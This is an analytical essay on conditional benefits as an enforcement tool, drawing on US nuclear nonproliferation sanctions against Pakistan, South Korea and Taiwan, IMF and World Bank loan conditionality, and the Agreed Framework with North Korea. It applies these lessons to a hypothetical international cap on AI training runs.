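| Symington (1976) | Supplying or receiving enrichment technology without full inspections | End of economic and military aid | If a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests and the state gives assurances that it won't build weapons |
| Glenn (1977), reprocessing | Supplying or receiving reprocessing technology | End of economic and military aid | If a cut-off would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or endanger American security |
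| Glenn, nuclear tests | A test by a state without recognised nuclear weapons | End of most aid, arms sales, government credit, bank loans to the government and some exports; American opposition to loans from international lenders | None, unless Congress passes a new law |
| Pressler (1985), Pakistan only | The president fails to certify each year that Pakistan has no nuclear device and that aid will significantly reduce the risk of its getting one | End of aid and government arms sales | None |

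Under the first two laws, aid continues until the president finds a breach. Highsmith notes that a president with reliable information about a breach has no discretion to ignore it, but someone still has to judge whether the information is reliable. Under the Pressler amendment, by contrast, aid to Pakistan would stop unless the president vouched for the country every year.

### Pakistan, 1977 to 1998

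Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India that turned East Pakistan into Bangladesh. It first tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States suspended aid in 1977 and resumed it in 1978, after France backed out of the sale. Matthew Fuhrmann counts these sanctions as a failure in a set of reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. France never delivered the plant, but Pakistan was already working on enrichment, its other route to a bomb.

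American intelligence found that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought from the Netherlands. In April 1979 President Carter cut off aid under the Symington amendment. The United States had detected the breach and was willing to punish it, but Pakistan had little to lose because it was receiving little American aid by then, and food aid continued.

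Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed to send weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being", as Hal Brands recounts in the collection by Maddux and Macdonald. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan for six years, and President Reagan offered $3.2 billion.

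The aid was now large, but the United States was no longer willing to cut it. Coe, another reviewer, argues that inducements failed in Pakistan because its leaders expected to receive them whether or not they stopped the nuclear programme.

The Pressler amendment of 1985 restored the threat only in part, because it required the president to certify only that Pakistan didn't possess a nuclear device. Senators had considered a stricter version, under which he would also have had to certify that Pakistan wasn't developing one. The Symington amendment had set the limit near the beginning of a programme, when a country received enrichment equipment. Under the Pressler amendment, Pakistan could enrich uranium and design a weapon while it continued to receive aid. Presidents Reagan and Bush made the certification every year until 1989, despite growing evidence of how close Pakistan was to a bomb.

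In the earlier example, a cut-off after one year deters breakouts with gains of up to about 457. If the cut-off comes only after nine years, roughly the time from Reagan's offer to the end of aid, the limit falls to about 223.

President Bush declined to certify Pakistan in October 1990. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before, so the United States needed Pakistan less. Pakistan lost more than half a billion dollars a year in aid, and the United States held back 28 F-16 fighter aircraft for which Pakistan had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars. The loss was serious this time, but it came too late, because Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb by then and would have had to give up that ability to get the aid back.

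India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton offered Pakistan renewed aid and the aircraft if it didn't respond with a test, but it tested on 28 May. The breach was obvious, and the Glenn amendment required Clinton to impose sanctions. According to Highsmith, these sanctions were so broad that they had a reputation as a "death sentence". But after eight years without most American aid, Pakistan had less to lose, and its government was under intense pressure at home to match India.

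The sanctions didn't last either. Within weeks Congress exempted credit for food exports, because American farmers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan. By the end of the year it had let the president waive most of the other penalties. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions in September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

American pressure may have helped keep Pakistan's nuclear weapons hidden and untested, even though it didn't stop Pakistan from building them. Rabinowitz and Miller, whose work Maddux and Macdonald review, find that Washington pressed for this restraint once it could no longer prevent the weapons. Bell (2023) likewise credits American policy with deals that kept Pakistan's arsenal out of public view. Pakistan didn't test until 1998, although it had little reason to before India's tests that year. An AI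 provider might similarly try to persuade a state not to deploy or share a model that it had already trained in breach of an agreement. This would be much harder to check, because running a model in a government building doesn't produce seismic waves as a nuclear test does.

### Why South Korea and Taiwan stopped

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, became interested in nuclear weapons around 1970, when the United States decided to withdraw one of its two army divisions from the country. By 1975 South Korea had agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger a loan from the US Export-Import Bank for a power reactor, wider nuclear cooperation and, eventually, the alliance itself. They also put pressure on France, and on Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor. South Korea cancelled the reprocessing plant in early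 1976.

In 1977, President Carter's plan to withdraw American ground troops revived South Korean interest in a bomb. Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, ended what was left of the programme in the early 1980s, after President Reagan promised that the troops would stay.

Taiwan started its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India had used, and began building facilities to extract plutonium. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing, and it dismantled some equipment in 1977. It later resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor.

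Taiwan had a lot to lose if the United States withdrew its support. In the mid-1980s nuclear power produced about half its electricity, in American-designed reactors that ran on American-enriched fuel, and the United States was its main source of weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Power reactors give a country skills and material it could use for a bomb, but Miller argues that they also make sanctions more damaging, and that regular purchases from foreign firms give intelligence agencies more chances to notice a secret programme. He describes his evidence for these two explanations as preliminary.

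The same could happen with AI. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on a hosted model becomes more vulnerable each year to a cut-off. But a country with enough chips might be able to switch to an open model in a few months, and Taiwan couldn't have replaced its fuel supplier that quickly.

The Taiwanese case is not clear-cut, because Taiwan broke its first promise and the United States needed an informant to stop the programme for good. Julia Macdonald points out in the reviews by Saunders and colleagues that Taiwan may have believed the earlier threats but carried on because it feared that the United States would abandon it even if it complied, or because it hoped to keep its work secret. *Understanding Nuclear Restraint* (Jacob, 2023) gives sanctions a more modest role. Its study of Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran finds that they have at times been a significant intermediary cause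 of a programme's end, either by limiting its resources or by changing the government's motives.

### Why imposed sanctions mostly fail

Successes like these are rare. According to Fuhrmann, Miller's book finds that sanctions against a programme already under way worked in only 3 of 22 cases. A provider could easily conclude that threatening to withdraw benefits is pointless.

Miller's explanation is that governments with a lot to lose never start a weapons programme, so sanctions fall mostly on those that have little to lose or want a bomb whatever the consequences. Fuhrmann compares this with speeding. We can't judge a traffic law by counting fines, because the count leaves out drivers who slowed down to avoid one.

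Suppose 30 governments would like a nuclear weapon, and 20 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions keeps 18 of those 20 from ever starting a programme. The other two start because they expect to avoid sanctions, but stop when the United States imposes them. The ten independent governments all start, and sanctions stop one of them. The United States has then imposed sanctions on 12 governments and stopped three, a success rate of 25 per cent. But threats and sanctions together have kept 21 of the 30 governments, or 70 per cent, from building a bomb. Counting only the sanctions a provider imposes therefore understates what its threats achieve.

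Sanctions can still stop a programme if the government did not expect them, or expected milder ones. Miller thinks South Korea and Taiwan did not expect sanctions, because they had started their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws in the 1970s. Iraq, and for a time Iran, gave in to broad international sanctions that were harsher than they had expected.

Anyone could use this argument to defend a useless threat, by claiming that it had deterred states that never wanted a weapon. Miller therefore needed a test that his theory could fail.

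*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* uses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. Miller's measure of dependence covers trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. He treats 1976 as the turning point, when the new laws made the threat of sanctions believable. If that threat discouraged states from seeking weapons, dependence should have mattered mainly after 1976, whereas if dependence alone was responsible, it should have mattered throughout the period.

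The results fit the second pattern. Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) reports that from the late 1970s onwards, dependence on the United States made states less likely to seek a bomb, and that this largely explains why fewer programmes began. Nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Miller also compiled a data set of American nonproliferation sanctions to test his theory's prediction that sanctions on programmes already under way mostly fail.

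Other things changed at about the same time, which weakens this test. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their export controls in the mid-1970s. Miller replies that the treaty can't have been enough to stop new programmes, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started them between 1970 and 1976. When he includes NPT membership in his statistical model, both membership and dependence reduce the chance that a state will pursue weapons. He also argues that export controls should have affected every importer, but the states that stopped starting programmes were the ones aligned with the United States.

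Jayita Sarkar, a historian and one of the reviewers, doubts that the threat was believable, because the United States made so many exceptions. Carter approved fuel for India, and Reagan armed Pakistan. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven, but replies that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s. He also admits that he has little evidence from inside the governments concerned. A document showing that a minister abandoned a planned weapons programme for fear of losing American support would be much stronger evidence than a correlation. Cleary, whose cases include South Korea and Pakistan, thinks optimism about America's ability to talk countries out of making nuclear fuel is misplaced.

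Miller still seems to offer the best available explanation of why so few American partners have tried to build a bomb, but it is much less certain that aid was the reason.

### Was it the aid or the protection?

Miller's measure of dependence combines aid and trade with American troops, so it is hard to tell from his results which of them mattered. The United States threatened to withhold a reactor loan from South Korea, but it also had some 40,000 soldiers between Seoul and North Korea, and Park surely valued the soldiers more than the loan.

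In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) uses West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 to argue that protection alone may not stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, contrary to the view that it makes them unnecessary. An ally in a dangerous region can never be certain that its protector will still be there in 20 years, so it may want a bomb as well. The protector then has to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds one and promise to stay if it doesn't. Gerzhoy expects this to work only if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces.

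Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds Gerzhoy's case about West Germany convincing. West Germany had a formal treaty guarantee and hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops as well as American nuclear weapons, but its leaders were still interested in having nuclear weapons of their own. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American allies and clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

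Miller thinks Gerzhoy is less clear about what the promise has to contain. West German interest in the bomb revived after President Johnson dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear force under shared control, even though the troops stayed. Miller also asks why allies start programmes if they can expect such threats. He answers that the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation before the 1970s.

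Threatening to abandon an ally can also backfire. It reminds the ally why it wanted a bomb, as Carter's plan to withdraw US troops from South Korea did. A nuclear arsenal can also partly replace the protection the ally would lose, so losing that protection would matter less if the programme succeeded. Threatening to cut off a loan has neither drawback, but a loan is worth much less to the state than protection.

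The United States could threaten Pakistan only with the loss of aid and weapons, because it had never committed to defending it against India, the enemy that worried Pakistan most. Miller suggests in his reply to Saunders and colleagues that a stronger formal alliance might have persuaded Pakistan to stop its nuclear programme. The objection that security ties mattered more than aid therefore seems largely right. Money and reactors probably helped in South Korea and Taiwan, but there is no clear case in which the threat of losing aid was enough by itself to stop a determined government.

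### What an AI provider would need

An AI provider that could withdraw only a hosted model would have less leverage than the United States had over Pakistan. To reproduce the successful cases, it would probably also have to threaten to withdraw something more valuable, such as military protection or access to its markets.

In the earlier example, the recipient loses 10 a year in a cut-off. Suppose the provider also gives the recipient protection worth 100 a year, and the recipient thinks there is only a one in five chance that the provider would end it. The expected loss rises from 10 to 30 a year, and the threat deters breakouts with gains of up to about 1,280 instead of 457. This ignores the possibility that powerful AI, like a bomb, would replace some of the protection.

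Threatening to withdraw protection as well as AI benefits needn't conflict with Pauly's advice to link each benefit to a single demand, because both would depend only on the cap on AI training. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) similarly recommends putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes.

The provider would also have to act early. A state breaks a rule like the Symington amendment by acquiring the means to build a weapon, which gives the provider years in which a cut-off can still change the outcome. The equivalent for AI would be a penalty for an undeclared cluster of chips. A rule that punished a state only once it possessed a forbidden model would take effect too late, as the Pressler amendment did. To enforce the earlier rule, though, the provider would need good intelligence, probably from informants like Chang as well as chip counts.

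For a threat to withdraw AI benefits to work, other suppliers would have to cooperate. American pressure worked in South Korea partly because France accepted the loss of its reprocessing contract and Canada used its reactor sale as leverage. If China kept supplying models and chips to a state that the United States had cut off, the American threat would be much weaker.

The provider's hardest task would be punishing states that it needs. A country that hosts American bases, or makes a part that American chip factories can't get elsewhere, might reasonably expect to keep its benefits, as Pakistan kept its aid in the 1980s. Removing the president's power to waive the penalty would help only until Congress also wanted an exception, which took less than two months in 1998.

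## Does IMF and World Bank conditionality change what governments do?

Conditional loans seem to have left a larger record than any other attempt to influence policy with money that the provider can withhold. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are struggling to pay for imports or foreign debts, and the World Bank lends for economic development. Both have made hundreds of loans on condition that the borrower changes its economic policy. Reinsberg and Stubbs collected data on compliance in all 763 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2015, whereas Miller had only 22 cases of sanctions against nuclear programmes to study. Each IMF programme has written conditions and payment dates, so researchers can often tell whether a government kept its promise and, if it didn't, whether it still got the money.

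On the whole, governments that already wanted to reform did so, many others took the money and changed little, and the lenders usually kept paying. Such lending continues, and in the year to April 2026 the IMF provided $40 billion to 18 countries, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026).

### How a conditional loan works

Suppose a country has almost run out of dollars. Its finance ministry negotiates a three-year programme with IMF staff, and the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member governments, approves it. Before the government gets any money, it may have to take steps called *prior actions*, such as raising the price of petrol. The IMF then pays the loan in instalments, or *tranches*, and reviews the government's conduct before each one.

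A review covers several kinds of condition. *Performance criteria* are binding and measurable, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit. *Indicative targets* are also numerical, but missing one doesn't block payment by itself. *Structural benchmarks* are reforms, such as a new law on state-owned companies. If the government misses a performance criterion, the Board can withhold the next tranche or grant a *waiver*. It usually grants waivers because the miss was small or temporary, or because the government has corrected it. If the government and the IMF can't agree on what to do, the review doesn't go ahead and payments stop, which is called an *interruption*. The World Bank's adjustment loans, introduced in 1980 to support economic reform, also tied tranches to conditions.

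The IMF (2026) reported that Benin had met all its performance criteria for June 2025 and all its indicative targets for September, and had been slightly late with one benchmark. Egypt, by contrast, missed a performance criterion and asked for a waiver, and the IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt* (2026) describes its plan to sell state assets as stalled. Earlier reviews had run so late that the IMF extended Egypt's $8 billion programme to December 2026, according to Ahram Online's *IMF's latest review highlights risks, reform progress*. The IMF still completed Egypt's next review, which released about $1.8 billion.

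### Does the lender's effort matter?

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, studied 220 reform programmes that the World Bank supported between 1980 and 1995. The Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of its management, judged that 36 per cent had failed. It checked whether reform had happened, for instance whether trade had become freer, as well as whether the government had met the conditions on paper.

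The table compares the successes and failures among the 182 loans with the fullest data.

| | 117 successful loans | 65 failed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with an elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
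| Staff weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |

The borrowing countries' politics differed much more than their loans did. With other factors at their average, a recently elected government had about a 95 per cent chance of success, compared with about 65 per cent for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. Political instability and deep ethnic divisions made success less likely.

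The failed loans received almost 50% more supervision than the successful ones. Bank staff spent more time on loans that were going wrong, so this doesn't mean that supervision caused the failures. Dollar and Svensson therefore used differences in staff time that came from factors such as a country's region and population, which seemed to have no direct effect on reform. They found no relationship between the Bank's effort and success, and concluded that the role of donors is "to identify reformers not to create them".

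That conclusion is a little stronger than the numbers support. After the correction, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a substantial benefit from careful preparation or no benefit at all. Domestic politics clearly mattered, but it left a lot unexplained. The political factors alone predicted only 75 per cent of outcomes correctly, while guessing "success" every time would have been right about 64 per cent of the time.

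Dollar and Svensson acknowledge that they could not test whether the offer of a loan makes reform more likely, because every programme in their sample came with one. They cite the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who found that major reforms had all begun with a committed government, but that aid then helped that government keep its political support. A loan can also help a government commit to reform by making a later change of policy more expensive. This would give investors more reason to believe that the reform will last, though the effect is weaker if the lender also pays governments that fail to reform.

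### What repeated loans achieved

The economist William Easterly (2005) studied countries that received repeated adjustment loans from the IMF and World Bank. None of the 20 countries that received the most loans between 1980 and 1999 both grew reasonably and avoided serious policy distortions, such as very high inflation. About half of all recipients had severe distortions, regardless of how many loans they had received. He also tried to isolate the effect of the loans statistically and found no improvement in policy or growth.

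One reason may be that a government that fails to deliver a reform can be paid to promise it again. Paul Collier, another economist, observed that Kenya had sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in 15 years.

Lodewijk Smets and Stephen Knack (2014) reached a more favourable result in *World Bank Lending and the Quality of Economic Policy*. They found that a country's economic policy improved as it accumulated policy loans, although each loan added less than the one before. Adding conditions had a similar effect, but beyond some point more conditions may have made policy worse. They argue that earlier studies found weaker effects because they mixed loans for economic policy with loans for other purposes, such as reforming schools or the civil service.

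They measured policy mainly with the Bank's own country ratings. Bank staff might rate a government more highly because it had met the conditions of a Bank loan, but other measures gave similar results. The Bank had started to pay mainly for reforms that governments had already completed, which may partly explain why the record was better than the one Easterly studied.

The newest evaluation, the IMF's own *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), covers 132 programmes that the Executive Board approved between 2018 and 2024. Geo News' *Making stabilisation last* (2026) reports that governments met more than 80 per cent of the structural conditions, some of them late, but that only 27 per cent of the reforms meant to build on one another went deeper at each step. A government can therefore meet most of its conditions without changing much. When tax revenue was lower than expected,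 for example, governments tended to meet their deficit targets by cutting investment, which was supposed to produce the growth that the programme relied on.

According to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, the review found that countries which took timely and lasting measures had rebuilt their financial reserves, while repeated shocks and failures to carry out the programme prevented recovery in others. Outside researchers tend to be more critical. Rinner, Gallagher and Ray (2026), in *Adjustment without Accumulation*, summarise the literature as finding, with some exceptions, that IMF programmes have had limited success in reaching their economic goals.

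### When nobody could meet the conditions

Governments can break conditions without acting in bad faith. In *Unimplementable by Design?* (2022), Reinsberg, Stubbs and Alexandros Kentikelenis asked whether some IMF programmes failed because of their design. They found that programmes with more conditions were more likely to be interrupted.

The number of conditions explains much of this. Suppose a government has a 98 per cent chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others. It has an 82 per cent chance of meeting all of 10 conditions, but only a 40 per cent chance of meeting all of 45, which is roughly the average in Dollar and Svensson's data. With 45 conditions, the lender must either forgive most borrowers or cut off governments that have done almost everything it asked. Once the lender is used to forgiving governments that tried and failed, one that never meant to comply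 can pretend that it tried too.

The lender could also have given longer lists of conditions to the governments it trusted least. If so, both the long lists and the interruptions would result from distrust, and shortening the lists would help less than the correlation suggests.

The IMF has accepted part of the criticism. In its *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024), it asks staff for better-focused conditions that suit the country and for more "ownership", meaning that the government itself wants the reform. In September 2026 the Board again said that programmes should avoid excessive conditions. But most directors also supported early budget cuts and tax rises where feasible, and any government would find such conditions hard to own. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) criticises this approach as shock therapy that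 puts the burden on ordinary people.

### Why the effect of a loan is so hard to measure

Governments usually go to the IMF because something has gone wrong, so comparing borrowers with other countries can make the loans look harmful. Suppose borrowers' budget deficits average 8 per cent of national income before the loan and 5 per cent afterwards, while other countries' deficits average 2 per cent. Suppose also that the borrowers' deficits would have fallen to 6 per cent without the loan, as the crisis passed. The loan then reduced deficits by 1 percentage point. But the borrowers' deficits are still 3 points higher than other countries', and a comparison with the borrowers' own past would overstate the reduction as 3 points.

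The same problem affects Easterly's list of repeat borrowers. A country whose first programme works has less need for more, so the countries with the most loans will include many failures even if the typical loan helps. He therefore looked for variation in lending that was unrelated to a country's economic troubles.

Researchers often use political alignment for this purpose, because a country that votes with the United States at the United Nations may get loans more easily for reasons unrelated to its economy. But *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a Boston University policy brief, reports that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are also more likely to receive loans with less stringent conditions. A study that relies on such loans may therefore measure conditionality where it is weakest and underestimate the effect a strictly enforced condition could have.

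The lending record also has the problem Miller found in the sanctions data, since a lender never has to cut off a government that complies for fear of losing the money. The many failed programmes are good evidence that lenders let borrowers break promises without penalty, but much weaker evidence of how governments would behave if lenders enforced their conditions.

### Why lenders keep paying

Dollar and Svensson report that the World Bank paid out almost all of its adjustment loans in full, even when the borrower had not met the conditions. This finding matters more for an AI provider than any estimate of the effect on growth, because borrowers learn to expect the money whether or not they comply, as Pakistan did with American aid in the 1980s.

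Incentives inside the agencies are part of the explanation. Gus Edgren, a former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, described how donors and recipients both gain from paying out as much money as planned. A board or parliament notices unspent funds and may cut the next year's budget. If a project fails, the evaluation comes years later, when most of the people responsible have moved to other jobs. A manager therefore has good reason to approve a loan to a government that is unlikely to reform, spend a lot of time supervising it, and pay it out even if the reforms don't happen.

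Lenders may also keep paying because they want to help the poor. They will find it hard to stop the money when a government breaks its word, since people who did nothing wrong would lose clinics or food subsidies. The government knows this, so it has less reason to fear losing aid, and it may even have less reason to reduce poverty if poverty brings in aid.

Old debts can also make it harder for a lender to withhold new loans. A country that gets no new money may stop repaying what it already owes, and the lender would then have to admit a loss. The lender may prefer to lend again so that the country can repay the earlier loan. Refusing becomes harder as the amount already lent grows.

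Finally, the political scientist Randall Stone (2004) found that rich countries intervened to stop the IMF from enforcing its conditions on governments they favoured. He used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study why IMF lending had achieved so little there. Enforcement was weaker for countries with influence, which he measured by American aid, membership of postcolonial organisations and voting at the United Nations. Reinsberg and Stubbs likewise note that countries friendly with powerful donors such as the United States regain access to IMF loans much faster than others.

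The threat is much weaker if the benefit is soon restored. In the earlier example, a cut-off deters a state from breaking the agreement for a gain of up to about 457. If the benefit were restored after one year, that limit would fall to about 87.

Such suspicions persist. Dawn's *The lender that governs*, an opinion article from May 2026, argues that loans to Ukraine and Egypt have made the IMF an instrument of geopolitical stabilisation. It also cites the IMF's own evaluation office as saying that the perception of unequal treatment is damaging the IMF's credibility. Both countries also faced a war or its effects, so generous treatment doesn't prove favouritism. Other borrowers may still conclude that geopolitical importance helps a country more than meeting the IMF's conditions does.

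### Making recipients compete for a shared fund

In *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), Svensson proposed a way to make the lender's threat more believable. A donor would promise one sum to a group of countries, rather than a separate loan to each, and divide it according to how well each had reformed.

Suppose a donor has 100 units of aid for two equally poor countries. If it has set aside 50 for each and one doesn't reform, withholding that country's 50 hurts its poor and leaves the donor with unspent money. With a shared fund, the donor can give that 50 to the country that did reform. The money still helps poor people and the donor still spends its budget, so two of the main reasons to keep paying the country that didn't reform disappear.

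Comparing countries also helps the donor to judge excuses. If exports fall in every country in the group, the cause is probably the world economy, but if they fall in only one, its government's policies are more likely to be responsible.

The scheme depends on the recipients being comparable. If one country is much poorer than the others, or hosts an important military base, the donor will still be tempted to pay it. A country that tries hard could also lose money merely because its neighbour did better, and governments that know one another well might agree not to compete.

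The closest thing to a large trial is the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency founded in 2004. It chooses recipients by their past performance. Each country gets a scorecard, based largely on outside data, covering matters such as corruption, health spending and trade policy. To qualify, a country generally has to score above the median for its income group on enough of these measures, so countries compete for money to some extent.

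Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc (2006) found that, after adjusting for general trends, potential recipients improved on 25 per cent more indicators after the MCC was created than before. Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher (2012) found a strong response on corruption immediately after the MCC was announced, which faded as countries became less certain when they would be paid and how much. That uncertainty may have weakened the incentive, but the response may also have faded because the countries most able to improve did so first.

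This evidence is more encouraging than most of the record on loans, but it is about the prospect of gaining money. There is less evidence on what happens when the MCC takes money away, and it is harder to interpret. In 2011 the MCC put a grant of about $350 million to Malawi on hold after police killed protesters, and it suspended the grant the following March. It restored the grant in June 2012, after the president had died in office and his successor had changed course. The suspension may have encouraged that change, but it had not persuaded the previous government to give in.

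An AI provider could use part of Svensson's idea by taking computing power away from a state that broke the training cap and offering it to the states that complied. Those states would then have a reason to press for enforcement, but only while computing power is scarce, because otherwise they would gain nothing from a cut-off. Ranking the recipients would make less sense, because a state either stays below the cap or doesn't, and governments competing for the same servers might accuse one another falsely.

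### Would a cap on AI training be easier to enforce?

A ban on large training runs differs from economic reform in two ways that should help conditionality work. First, a government can fail to raise taxes because its officials lack the skills, a court objects or the price of oil falls, but it is very unlikely to train a frontier model by accident. A large forbidden run would therefore be strong evidence of intent or serious neglect, and the provider would have fewer honest failures to forgive. Second, economists argue about whether a given reform does any good, so a borrower can break a condition and claim to have been right, which would be harder for a government that had accepted a numerical cap.

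Most countries also give up little by staying below the cap today, because they couldn't train a model above it anyway. They would presumably comply at a high rate, but Dollar and Svensson's results give reason not to attribute that to the benefit. The provider would learn more about the benefit's effect from the few countries that could exceed the cap and had some wish to.

The comparison with IMF lending is less favourable once a cap becomes a working agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a state to find and declare its chips, admit monitors, police its companies and restrict some research. A country with a weak administration could easily miss a cluster or file a report late. If every such lapse counted as a breach, the provider would soon have to choose, as the IMF does, between granting constant waivers and cutting states off unreasonably. It would do better to threaten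 a full cut-off only for a short list of serious acts, such as running a large undeclared cluster.

The IMF can probably verify compliance more easily than a provider of AI benefits could. It can often see from the public accounts that a government has missed its deficit target, although governments sometimes misreport their figures. A hidden training run leaves no such record. The history of adjustment loans is discouraging because lenders often knew that the borrower had broken its promise and paid anyway. In the earlier example, a provider that discovered every breach after a year but acted on only one in four would deter gains of up to about 149 instead of 457.

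An AI provider would have its own reasons to keep supplying benefits, since its firms would lose customers and civilians would be harmed if it stopped. It has no old loans to protect, but it may have built data centres on the recipient's territory that the government there could seize.

Forgiving a violation could also do far more harm in an AI agreement than in an IMF program. If the IMF wrongly waives a missed target, it can be stricter at the next review, but an AI provider that excused a breakout might not get another chance if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence.

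IMF programmes are also temporary, whereas a cap on AI training would have to last, and so would the benefits offered for keeping to it. Pakistan's current programme ends in October 2027, roughly 16 months before its parliament's term does, according to Geo News. The government will then face an election with no more payments to lose under that programme. The IMF's review found that in election years governments with its standard loans typically missed their budget forecasts by about half a per cent of national income, even though the IMF was still monitoring them.

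## Should benefits come before, after or alongside restraint?

The IMF usually pays after the borrower has acted. A recipient of AI benefits might not accept that order. If it opened its data centres first, the provider could learn where the recipient's chips were and then withhold the benefit. The provider would also rather not go first, because the recipient could use its model for a year and then refuse to admit inspectors.

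Negotiations with North Korea and Iran tried to solve this problem by having both sides move in steps. The resulting agreements limited nuclear programmes for a time, but all of them broke down. Libya gave up its programme before it received most of the benefits, and other governments have treated the later overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi as a warning.

### Why small steps help, and where they fail

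Suppose each side gives up something it values at 100 and gets something it values at 150. If the provider hands over everything first and the recipient does nothing, the provider loses 100. If they split the exchange into ten equal steps, the provider hands over 10 and waits for a matching step. If none comes, it stops and has lost only 10. Pauly describes every concession as a bet that punishment won't follow, and splitting the exchange into small steps reduces the amount at stake in each bet.

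Carrying on also has to be worth more than stopping. Each completed step leaves each side 5 better off. If the recipient takes the provider's second instalment and gives nothing back, it saves 10 but loses 5 on each of the eight remaining steps, 40 in total. At the ninth step it would save 10 and lose only 5, and at the tenth it would save 10 and lose nothing. A provider that foresees this may withhold the last instalments, which gives the recipient less reason to complete the earlier steps. Applied to each earlier step in turn, the same reasoning can rule out even the first, as with the payments in Stafford and Trager's model.

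In theory, the steps could keep shrinking forever. If the first is worth 10 and each later one is worth nine-tenths of the one before, they add up to 100, and each side's future gains are always 4.5 times what it would save by stopping. Nobody can divide a stock of uranium forever, but a benefit that the provider renews every year has a similar effect, because the recipient always has future renewals to lose.

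Some benefits can't be divided. A half-built power station produces no electricity, and a country is either on a sanctions list or off it.

Steps that are hard to undo can also expose a side to a loss of much more than 10. Suppose that after six steps the recipient has destroyed equipment it valued at 60, while the provider has lifted sanctions that it can reimpose with a signature. The provider can take back the benefit of all six steps at once. Small steps protect both sides only if each can undo its earlier steps about as easily as the other can.

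Deals with more steps also take longer, which leaves more time for something else to go wrong. If each step carries a separate 5 per cent risk that an election, a war or an unrelated quarrel ends the deal, a three-step deal has an 86 per cent chance of completion and a ten-step deal has a 60 per cent chance.

### The Agreed Framework, 1994 to 2002

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, a partly built plant for extracting the plutonium and two larger reactors under construction. In the *Agreed Framework* (1994), signed on 21 October, North Korea promised to freeze all of these and eventually dismantle them. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, and to provide heavy fuel oil until the first one was running.

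| When | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes its reactors and extraction plant under IAEA monitoring | |
| Within three months | Reduces barriers to trade | Begin oil deliveries and reduce barriers to trade |
| Within six months, if possible | | Sign a contract for the new reactors |
| Once they have signed | Allows ordinary inspections at its other sites again | |
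| Until the first reactor works | Keeps the freeze | Deliver oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| When much of the reactor project is complete | Lets the IAEA check its past plutonium production | Then deliver the key nuclear components |
| When the project is complete (target 2003) | Finishes dismantling | |

North Korea moved first, with a freeze it could reverse. The United States supplied oil, which it couldn't recover but could stop sending. The hardest exchange, dismantlement for reactors, was due about nine years later. North Korea would get no electricity from the new reactors until the first was finished, so years of construction brought it little benefit.

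The work ran late, as the reactor contract took 14 months to conclude instead of six, and builders poured the first main concrete only in August 2002. That October, American officials confronted North Korea about a secret uranium enrichment programme. In November KEDO, the consortium building the reactors, decided to stop oil shipments starting in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and restarted Yongbyon. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003, with the reactors about a third complete, and cancelled the project in May 2006.

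KEDO blames North Korea for failing to do what the reactor contract required. The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but North Korea had also promised in the *Agreed Framework* to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment.

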